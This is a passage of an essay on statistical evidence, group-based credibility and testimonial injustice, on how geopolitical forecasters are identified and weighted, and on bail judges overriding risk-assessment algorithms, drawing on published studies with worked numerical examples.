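Silva (2023), in *Merely statistical evidence*, compares group statistics with a personal record in two cases about a phone stolen from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. In one case, you know that men in their community steal phones at least ten times as often as women. In the other, you know that Jake has stolen phones regularly for years and that Barbara has no criminal record. The chance that Jake did it is high in both cases, but Silva thinks that only Jake's own history justifies believing it outright. He takes the verdict on the first case as a starting point that many philosophers share, not as something he has proved. He also grants that the group figures can justify high confidence that Jake did it.

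Some philosophers explain such verdicts by *moral encroachment*, the view that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. Marley (2023), in *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, discusses Sarah Moss's version. In one example, a police officer sees a young Black man in a mostly white neighbourhood where somebody has recently committed a crime. According to a statistic she knows, young Black men are 70% more likely than their white peers to be guilty of some crime, and she judges that he is more likely to be guilty than other young people nearby. On Moss's view, the officer should consider the possibility that he is an exception to the statistic, because a false belief in his guilt would wrong him. Her evidence can't rule this possibility out, so she doesn't know that he is likely to be guilty, although she may be justified in being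 fairly confident of it.

Marley objects that moral risk can't be what prevents knowledge, since a designer who has tested a toy hundreds of times for a toxic chemical surely knows that it is safe, even though a mistake could seriously harm children. Moss could reply that higher stakes can oblige people to consider more possibilities without making them impossible to rule out. Hundreds of tests on the toy can rule out a dangerous dose, but no amount of data on other young men can show that this one isn't an exception.

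Silva's cases are harder for moral encroachment to explain. Wrongly believing that Jake is a thief would be about as bad for him in either case, so the stakes alone can't explain why his own record seems to justify the belief when the figures for men don't. Krauss replies that even if Moss is right about knowledge, she gives no good reason for her further claim that defendants have a right not to be convicted on anything less than knowledge.

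Marley's explanation is that statistics about marginalised groups are often unreliable. Suppose a shopkeeper has two suspects, one Black and one white, and has heard that young Black men are 70% more likely to shoplift than young white men. Even if the figure were correct and he knew nothing else, the chance that the Black suspect did it would be 1.7/2.7, or 63%, so he would be wrong more than a third of the time if he blamed the Black suspect.

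The figure could also come entirely from how it was collected. Suppose two groups of 1,000 shoppers each include 50 shoplifters. Guards watch one group more closely and catch 34 of its shoplifters, but catch only 20 from the other. The shop's records will make the closely watched group look 70% more likely to steal, even though both groups steal equally often. A class of witnesses or forecasters can also get an unfairly low average, for instance because its members received harder questions. Separating the questions by difficulty might even reverse the comparison.

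Marley thinks it is acceptable to draw the same kind of inference about a fraternity member from statistics on sexual violence by fraternity members. Whether it is acceptable depends on how researchers collected those figures, which nobody can tell from the group's social position. A history of biased policing is a strong reason to check a statistic, but it doesn't show whether a given figure is too high or too low. The philosopher Jessie Munton has argued that even an accurate generalisation can mislead people who apply it outside the circumstances in which it holds. For example, accurate figures from one city's shops may be a poor guide to shops in another city.

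### Discounting a witness because of her class

In the taxi problem, everyone knows how reliable the witness is. When nobody knows this about a speaker, as is often the case, a listener may trust her less because people in her group tend to be less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views about when we may believe what people tell us. *Reductionists* require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. *Non-reductionists* allow us to believe her unless we have a reason for doubt. Some reductionists think it is enough that people generally tell the truth, which is in effect a group average, with all speakers as the group. Critics object that people are far more reliable about the music they like than about politics. Evidence that the speaker's group does badly on the question at hand matters on either view, because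 it weakens a reductionist's reason for trusting her or gives a non-reductionist a reason for doubt.

Once a reasoner has a track record, the shrinkage formula used for the baseball players gives the weight her group membership should still have. Suppose her group's average accuracy is 60%, and she has been right on 90 of 100 questions. If the members' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, her estimated accuracy is (57 + 90)/195, or about 75%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, her estimated accuracy is about 87%.

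Suppose she is the witness who says the cab was blue. If the listener knows only her class average, the chance that she is right is 21%. If the listener also knows her record, the chance rises to 35% when members of the class differ little, and to 55% when they differ more. So two courts with the same witness and the same taxi figures could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how alike the members of her class are.

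One piece of evidence *screens off* another if it makes the other irrelevant once we know it. A personal record would completely screen off a witness's class if two people with identical records deserved equal trust whatever their classes. In practice it comes close to this as the record grows:

| Class average | Standard deviation of true accuracy | 90 right out of 100 | 900 right out of 1,000 |
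|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 points | 75.4% | 87.4% |
| 70% | 5 points | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| 60% | 15 points | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| 70% | 15 points | 88.5% | 89.8% |

With 100 answers and a small spread, whether she comes from the 60% class or the 70% class still makes a difference of more than five points. With the larger spread, the difference is about one point. Tripling the spread has roughly the same effect as making the record ten times as long, so anyone who wants to keep using the class against a person with a long record needs good evidence that its members are alike.

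A record of 90 out of 100 is evidence against the assumption that members differ little in accuracy. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation of true accuracy is only 5 points, records of 100 answers should have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and her record is more than four standard deviations above the average. It is much more likely that members differ more than the listener thought, that her questions were unusually easy, or that she belongs in some other class. If her questions were of the usual difficulty, 75% is probably too low an estimate of her true accuracy.

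### Testimonial injustice

In an influential 2007 account, the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that a speaker is wronged when prejudice leads a hearer to give the speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. She calls this *testimonial injustice*. One of her main examples comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Fricker understands prejudice as resistant to contrary evidence, which is why the jurors don't change their minds even though they hear enough to do so.

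Accurately discounting a witness's testimony need not be prejudice. A listener may trust a witness less because people in her position have done badly on this kind of question, and be ready to trust her more as soon as he sees a good record. Nobody thinks it prejudiced to give less weight to witnesses who were drunk, partly because drink causes mistakes, which is the kind of causal connection Thomson looks for. Ethnicity has no such connection with how well someone recognises a taxi, so a listener who thinks he has found a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups should first look for a difference in lighting, distance or the questions people were asked.

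Even accurate discounting has drawbacks that the reply leaves out. Listeners treat a witness who is right 90% of the time as if she were right 60% of the time until she can show otherwise. If they respond by not asking people like her, she never gets the chance to build a record, and they continue to base their trust in her on the class average. The incentive argument applies too, because people gain little from taking more care if others will discount them anyway.

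These drawbacks give a listener a reason to test people before relying on their group membership, and the test can be short. When members of the group differ a lot, about ten scored answers can be enough for a person's own record to count as much as the group average. When members are much alike, more answers are needed, and until then it is hard to avoid discounting what a person says because of their group.

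Most of these objections apply equally to trusting someone more because of their group. Someone who believes a surgeon is good because most surgeons are good would still believe it if this one were dangerous, so the belief isn't sensitive. The surgeon might be an exception, and the stakes are very high. Biased records can also make a group look better than it is as easily as they can make one look worse. In the shop, the guards' figures made one group look worse only by making the other look better.

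Fricker treats giving someone too much credibility as a different matter, and holds that it does not typically wrong the person who receives it. But it can harm someone else, as José Medina and others have argued in reply. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other on a yes/no question that was evenly balanced beforehand, and their own records give no reason to prefer either. If a listener treats one as 80% reliable and the other as 60% reliable because of the groups they belong to, he will conclude that the first has about a 73% chance of being right. He may describe this as giving the first witness extra credibility, but it also lowers the probability he assigns to the second witness being right from 50% to about 27%.

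A professional qualification is usually a better reason for extra trust than a social background, because training can make people more accurate and examiners can refuse those who fail. But it supports trust only on the kinds of question the training covers, so a surgeon's licence is weak evidence that her election forecasts are accurate.

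## Finding the best forecasters in a geopolitical tournament

If a forecaster has a long scored record, we have little need for the average of their group, but few people outside sport have such a record. Intelligence analysts, for example, often make forecasts too vague to score. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, collected and scored numerical forecasts of world events from thousands of volunteers.

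The project was one of five university teams in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and the teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They answered whichever questions they liked, could revise a forecast until the question closed, and were paid the same regardless of accuracy.

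The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the twelve groups, roughly the top 2%, and put these sixty *superforecasters* into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The tournament added up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so always answering 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5 here, not 0.25.

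| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters defied regression towards the mean two years in a row. The first year's ranking therefore can't have been pure luck.

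Luck may still have played a part. The project gave each winner eleven excellent teammates just as the retest began, and any benefit from the new teams could have hidden a decline as the winners' luck ran out. Because the project moved the top five from every group, no equally good forecasters stayed behind for comparison.

### How stable the rankings were

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides cleaner evidence because its main analysis leaves out the elite teams. It covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over the same two years. Everyone took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, and the average person tried 121 questions. The average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who always gave every outcome the same probability.

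Since people chose their own questions, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people do well or badly across questions, and got 0.88. Alpha is near 0 if the differences between people are all luck and near 1 if they are almost entirely lasting.

An alpha of 0.88 can also be read as a shrinkage weight, because both estimate how much of the variation in records comes from lasting differences. In the earlier formula, k is about 17 if that weight applies to a record of 121 questions, and about 27 if it applies to all 199. Either way, a forecaster's own record would count for more than the group average after a few dozen questions, compared with about 170 at-bats for the batters.

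A simpler test in the same paper gave a similar result. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each tried about 15 of them. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart.

Talent explains only part of this consistency. People who had received training did better throughout, as did people in teams, so a forecaster hired away from a good team may become less accurate. The strongest single predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, which may reflect spare time as much as ability.

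AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives two more figures from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book about the project. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. At that correlation, a forecaster two standard deviations above average one year should expect to be about 1.3 above average the next.

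Choosing forecasters by rank makes some turnover practically certain, because luck affects who near the cutoff makes the top 2%. The number of places is also fixed, so every newcomer pushes somebody out even if nobody has got worse.

Given that correlation, 70% is surprisingly high. If scores in both years followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference, and keeping the title may have been easier than winning it. So the 70% figure is a poor guide to how often someone who wins another tournament and goes back to working alone will finish near the top again.

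### Few resolved questions, hard ones and late ones

At the start of a tournament nobody has a record, so the organisers can judge forecasters only by test results. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*, examined how quickly records become more useful than tests. Their data came from a later IARPA tournament and covered 326 volunteers and 188 questions in 2018, and 547 paid online workers and 398 questions in 2019.

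Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge and background, including education, together explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between the volunteers and 11% of those between the paid workers. The researchers then ordered the questions by when their answers became known. They calculated forecasters' records on the first 10 questions, the first 20 and so on, up to 80 in the first year, and used these records along with the test results to predict accuracy on later questions. In both years, past performance was a better predictor than the test results by the time 20 questions had resolved.

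But "past performance" included how active people had been. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than their estimated skill did. The average volunteer answered only 14 of the 188 questions, so after 20 questions had resolved, most volunteers had very few scored answers. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session, activity varied much less, and estimated skill was the better predictor from the start.

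The quality of the skill estimate also depends on which questions people answered and when. Comparing people only with others who answered the same question largely solves the case-mix problem of differing difficulty. Timing needs a separate correction because questions get easier as their closing dates approach. In the table above, trained people working alone scored 0.24 in the last week, about the same as superforecasters in the first week. A raw average would therefore overestimate the skill of people who usually waited to forecast.

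*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring school tests, can handle both problems. Himmelstein and colleagues used a version that predicts the accuracy of each forecast from the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and the time remaining. It also estimates how well each question separates good forecasters from poor ones, since a question everybody gets right is little help in telling them apart. After 80 resolved questions in 2018, predictions that used this skill estimate explained 57% of the differences in later accuracy. A simpler adjustment for difficulty and time explained 41%, and an adjustment for difficulty alone explained 34%. On fresh questions, the first two methods did about equally well and both beat the third. Correcting for time therefore seems worthwhile, but the more elaborate model may not be.

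A fair comparison of skill may still not be the one a listener needs. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues complain that research on superforecasters doesn't fully account for time, and they propose a score that weights accuracy more heavily as time passes. A government that needs months to prepare for a war would probably want early forecasts to count most instead.

### Judging forecasters before the answers are known

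Some questions won't resolve for decades, so a forecaster's record on them isn't available. One substitute is to score forecasters by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's pooled forecast. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) calls these *proxy scores* and credits them to Jens Witkowski and colleagues. A forecaster who says 35% when the pooled forecast is 30% gets a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025.

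The method works if the crowd's forecast is the event's true probability. Call that probability c and the forecaster's answer p. The forecaster's expected squared error is then

(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The second term is the same for everybody, so ranking people by their distance from the crowd gives the same order as ranking them by expected accuracy. Real crowds are less reliable, but they are usually more accurate than most of their members, so people whose forecasts stay close to the crowd's tend to be accurate too. Atanasov and Himmelstein list five kinds of evidence about skill, roughly in order of strength. Comparisons with other people's forecasts come second, after scored accuracy and ahead of behaviour, psychological tests and expertise.

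The method badly misjudges a forecaster who correctly disagrees with the crowd. Suppose the crowd says 30%, one forecaster says 80% and her colleague says 35%, and the event's real chance is 80%. Her proxy penalty is 0.25, a hundred times her colleague's, and anyone who copied the crowd would get a perfect score. But her expected squared error is 0.16, while her colleague's is about 0.36.

She would lose her reputation even if she rarely dissented. If she is within 5 points of the crowd on 95 questions and differs by 50 points on the other five, her average penalty is about the same as that of someone who differs from the crowd by 12 points every time. Proxy scores can help find people who are about as good as the crowd, but they can't identify anyone who is better. Using superforecasters as the crowd would give people a better target, but someone who forecast better than the superforecasters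 would still lose points for disagreeing with them.

A test avoids this problem. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). It includes some real forecasting questions and measures abilities such as sensitivity to base rates, which predict accuracy even after allowing for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters.

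That is impressive for an hour's work, but it can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose the test predicts that one candidate will be more accurate than another by half a standard deviation. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, the first candidate will be more accurate only about 76% of the time. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organiser who accepted only the top quarter would have turned away about a third of them. According to the newsletter *Telling the Future*, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters. The test may therefore be more useful for deciding whom to leave out than for choosing one person to follow.

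### Four ways to use a ranking

Once the organisers have a ranking, they could follow the person at the top, average everybody, average a few of the best, or give everyone a different weight. Suppose twenty people estimate a quantity. They all share a typical error of 2, which no amount of averaging will remove. Five experts also have independent errors of their own, typically 3, and the other fifteen have larger ones. The expected squared errors are:

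| | Others' own errors typically 6 | Others' own errors typically 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best person | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Average all twenty | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Average the five experts | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Weight everyone as well as possible | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Following one expert is by far the worst policy in both columns, even though she is more accurate than most of the group. Averaging only the experts helps when the others are much less accurate, but otherwise it discards useful information. It also requires knowing who the experts are. If a short track record led us to include two of the weaker people among the chosen five, the error in the second column would rise from 5.8 to 13.1, far above the 7.9 from averaging everybody.

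In this example the best weights depend only on accuracy, because everyone's errors are independent. When people share information, the best weights also depend on how correlated their errors are. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same answer while the twentieth gives a very different answer. If each has a typical error of 10 and the twentieth's errors are independent of the others', the expected squared error is 100 for any one forecaster and 90.5 for the average of all twenty. Weighting by accuracy changes nothing, because their records are equally good, but giving the twentieth forecaster half the total weight reduces the expected squared error to 50.

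The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed finding such people with *contribution scores*, which compare the crowd's accuracy with and without a given member. Removing the twentieth forecaster raises the squared error by 9.5, while removing any one of the others lowers it by about 0.5. So a contribution score ranks first the person a proxy score would rank last, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. It is still only a guide to the weights, because keeping only the members with positive scores would leave the twentieth forecaster alone and bring the error back up to 100.

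The Good Judgment Project's official forecasts gave more weight to people who had better records or put in more effort, and less to old forecasts, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The project then took the geometric mean of the odds and usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step known as *extremizing*. If everyone says 70% for different reasons, the combined evidence may justify a higher figure. The final forecasts were up to 60% more accurate than a simple average from a control group.

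We can't credit the weights with all of that. An expert interviewed by AI Impacts suspected that extremizing had been a lucky choice, since it should usually help a little and occasionally do great damage. Training and teamwork may also have contributed, since the comparison was with a control group.

Himmelstein and colleagues isolated the effect of weighting by combining the same people's forecasts in different ways. With the volunteers, every weighting scheme beat the simple average, but only by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of forecast accuracy. More sophisticated measures of skill added little in the first year and had no clear benefit in the second. Most of the benefit came from using any reasonable method to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

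Individuals sometimes beat the algorithm. AI Impacts notes that one superforecaster did so in the second year, but nobody had named that person in advance. If each of sixty superforecasters had only an independent 5% chance of beating it, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 95%.

### When to follow one forecaster

A listener with one forecaster's record and a crowd's record on the same questions can calculate how much weight each deserves. Let H be the forecaster's Brier score in its common form, C the crowd's, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the forecaster gets a weight of w and the crowd gets the rest, the algebra that applied to the three estimates of the bridge's length gives

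combined Brier score = w × H + (1 − w) × C − w(1 − w) × D

This is lowest when

w = 1/2 + (C − H) / (2D)

with w set to 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. Suppose the forecaster's score is 0.10 and her forecasts typically differ from the crowd's by 20 percentage points, so that D is 0.04:

| Crowd's Brier score | Weight on the forecaster | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0% | 0.060 |
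| 0.08 | 25% | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.090 |
| 0.12 | 75% | 0.098 |
| 0.14 | 100% | 0.100 |

She should get all the weight only if her lead over the crowd is at least as large as the average squared gap between their forecasts. If their forecasts typically differed by 40 percentage points, she would need a lead of 0.16 before the listener could safely ignore the crowd. With a smaller lead she should still get most of the weight, and she can deserve some even when the crowd is more accurate than she is.

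These leads must be in true accuracy, and a short record is likely to exaggerate the lead of anyone singled out because of it. Suppose she is ahead by 0.02, and her forecasts typically differ from the crowd's by 20 percentage points. If the size of their disagreements is unrelated to how surprising the outcomes are, she would need about 150 shared questions for her lead to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of the luck in it). That would be good evidence that she is better than the crowd, but the formula would still give the crowd a quarter of the weight.

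## Bail judges and radiologists who can overrule an algorithm

Someone who has both a forecaster's probability and a crowd's can average them, but a bail judge must either release or detain a defendant, so when she disagrees with an algorithm's recommendation, only one of them can be followed. American courts often let the judge make the final decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used that power. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and 10% did better. The 2023 working paper gives the same figures and describes the data and method in detail.

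The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of the total. Judges could ignore the recommendation for any reason. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

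These judges' records are unusually easy to compare. By law they may consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends, so there is little dispute about what counts as a mistake. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so no judge can owe a good record to easier cases.

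A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases a different share of them, will match its misconduct rate in this comparison.

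### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime, so a judge's record doesn't count the people she detained needlessly. We also can't compare her directly with the algorithm, because it would have released some of the people she detained. Guessing what they would have done doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the guess. If none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and if all of them would have, none did.

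The researchers worked around this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone whose score falls in the lowest 80%. Because cases reach the judges almost at random, each judge's defendants from this group are about equally risky on average. If one judge releases 80% of her defendants in this group and 12% of those released misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 13% misbehave, a line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. No outcomes would be missing at that rate, so 14% is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly these people.

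With the real data, the researchers fitted a line through all 62 judges. They repeated this for score cutoffs corresponding to release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and joined the estimates into a curve. They could then compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the curve at her release rate. The method can't show what any one detained defendant would have done, but the comparison needs only the average for the group.

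Extending the line beyond the data is the riskiest step. It matters less at low scores, where some judges released everybody. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### How the judges compared

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to detain (standard error 14 points). If the city had released everybody, about 14.7% would have misbehaved, compared with 15.9% of the people the judges actually released. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. That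 estimate is very uncertain (standard error about 6 points), but it is lower than one would expect if the judges had detained the most dangerous people.

The 10% who did better amount to about six judges. The standard error of this share is about 6 percentage points, so the true number could be from almost none to about fourteen. The share also depends on the algorithm. The city used a simple points system, and when Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

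Judges' poor results on this measure don't seem to come from caring about something it leaves out, since the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in whom they released, so the weaker judges don't seem to have been trading accuracy for racial fairness.

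### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad judges, the researchers called a judge "low-skill" if she had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The "high-skill" label is generous, because it includes a judge with an 85% chance of being worse. Based on the averages for each group, high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases, so the group is larger than the 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm.

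The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and the two imitations performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Some of the difference in performance was bound to appear, though, because the researchers had sorted the judges into groups by their results in the same cases.

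More specific evidence supports this. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges also lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed theirs. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors, especially race, and the high-skill ones to mental health, drug use and money. The survey is only suggestive because it had so few respondents.

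High-skill judges were also more likely to order supervision or drug treatment, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment makes people less likely to reoffend, some of the better judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it, much as the panel made its questions easier by searching the archives. The difference doesn't matter if a court only wants less misconduct, but a court trying to copy the better judges should know whether to copy their predictions or their conditions of release.

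### Whether a court could pick them out

Even a record of several hundred cases reflects a lot of luck. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 people, and luck alone would typically move the misconduct rate of 500 people by 1.6 points. Suppose judges are truly worse than the algorithm by an average of 2.4 points, with their differences following a bell curve and 90% of them doing worse than the algorithm. If they all had an average caseload, about 16% would look better than the algorithm, but only about four in ten of those would actually be better.

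Angelova and colleagues corrected for this noise with a method that estimates what share of the judges are better without identifying which ones. The correction considerably raised the share who did worse. They warn that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs.

A judge's record still helps predict later performance. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers estimated performance from the earlier half of each judge's cases, shrank the estimates towards the average, and compared them with the later half. The correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise. Judges whose earlier cases predicted one extra point of misconduct had, on average, 0.69 of a point extra in the later ones (standard error 0.27). The strength of the link is therefore uncertain, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

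Characteristics that a court could look up before a judge had decided any cases were much less useful. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't reliably predict who was high-skill, and neither did how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. But the researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. The evidence for barring former police officers from overriding the algorithm is therefore weak, and a ban would also face the usual objections to judging people by the group they belong to.

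### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

An experiment can avoid extrapolating beyond the data. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants using their age and criminal history. The judge then either set cash bail or released the defendant on a signature, with no deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

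Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody can see what a defendant who got cash bail would have done if released on a signature. But randomisation makes it possible to measure whether the tool reduces needless cash bail. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and judges see the recommendation only for the first. About the same number in each group would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If 620 people in the first group and 600 in the second are released that way and stay out of trouble, then about 20 fewer people in the first group got cash bail needlessly, whatever the unknown total is.

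In the real trial, the judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often when shown its recommendation, but was no more accurate. The analysis used only about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, by Griffin, Danser and colleagues, also reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, with no corresponding change in new crime.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how the tool would have done by itself. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge. The judge was the better choice if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again, but below that ratio the data couldn't show which was better. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3,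 an open-source language model, and it was harsher than the judge too. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence of what a current one would do.

The algorithm beat most judges in one place and a judge beat the tool in the other, but the comparisons differed as well as the places and tools. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. In Wisconsin the tool kept its own cutoff, so its errors include any caused by a cutoff that was too harsh. A tool could therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still lose to her in the Wisconsin comparison. In that case, the remedy would be to move the cutoff before deciding who may override the tool.

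### Should courts forbid overriding?

Even if nine judges in ten do harm when they override the algorithm, forbidding overrides may not be the best policy, because it would also stop the judge who does good. Suppose ten judges each override 100 recommendations a year, without changing how many people they release. Nine of them each cause 3 extra offences, and the tenth prevents 5.

| Who may override | Expected change in offences |
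|---|---|
| Everyone | +22 |
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the good judge | −5 |
| Those who pass a test that the good judge passes 80% of the time and each weak judge 20% | +1.4 |
| Those who pass a test that the good judge passes 80% of the time and each weak judge 10% | −1.3 |

The court should forbid overriding if it can't tell the judges apart. If it can, a ban allows 5 offences that the good judge would have prevented. A real test would make mistakes, and because there are nine weak judges for every good one, it has to be very good at screening out the weak ones. The test that passes a fifth of them is worse than a ban, even though it usually passes the good judge.

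Whether a ban is justified depends on the judges' average effect, not the share of bad judges, even when nobody can tell which judges are bad. If the tenth judge prevented 30 offences instead of 5, letting everyone override would leave 3 fewer offences than a ban. In the mid-Atlantic city, the average judge made things worse, so banning those judges from overriding would reduce misconduct compared with letting them all override.

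A court that wanted to make exceptions could use shrinkage to decide how good a record to require. Under the bell curve assumed earlier, a judge's own record gets as much weight as the average for all judges after about 460 cases, or two and a half years' work for the average judge. With 610 cases, her record would have to be about 1.8 points better than the algorithm's before the court could expect her overrides to help. With 2,000 cases, a lead of a little over half a point would be enough.

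But exempting the good judges might not achieve much. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. On the same bell curve, a court that knew every judge's true skill could prevent only about 11 more by letting the good ones overrule the algorithm. The curve may underestimate the best judges, as it would have underestimated Clemente. Still, in this city nearly all the benefit would probably come from stopping the weak judges from overruling the algorithm, so banning all overrides would be a small mistake even if the court could identify the good judges.

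Banning overrides also makes it harder to identify skilled judges, because judges no longer build a record of overrides. The court could ask judges to write down what they would have done and then follow the algorithm anyway. If a judge would have detained someone whom the algorithm released, that person's later conduct helps show whether the judge was right. But if the judge would have released someone whom the algorithm detained, the court can't observe how that person would have behaved after release. Slightly more than half of the overrides in the city were decisions to detain, so this method could score them. To score the rest, the court would have to let judges release some defendants against the algorithm's advice. Those releases could also help improve the algorithm, since Angelova and colleagues suggest giving it the information that skilled judges use.

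Permission to overrule the tool could depend on the case instead of the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best simple rule for when the Wisconsin judge should follow the tool. Under the rule they found, she would follow the tool only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. The improvement over ignoring the tool was tiny, so this is weak evidence for letting the tool decide even those cases.

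How often judges override an algorithm depends only partly on formal rules. Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't (Albright, 2025). Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who overrides loses that protection, so even a good judge may follow advice she thinks is wrong. Punishing her for every override that turns out badly would probably make this worse. Evaluating her over many cases would be fairer and more informative.

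### Which radiologists gain from AI

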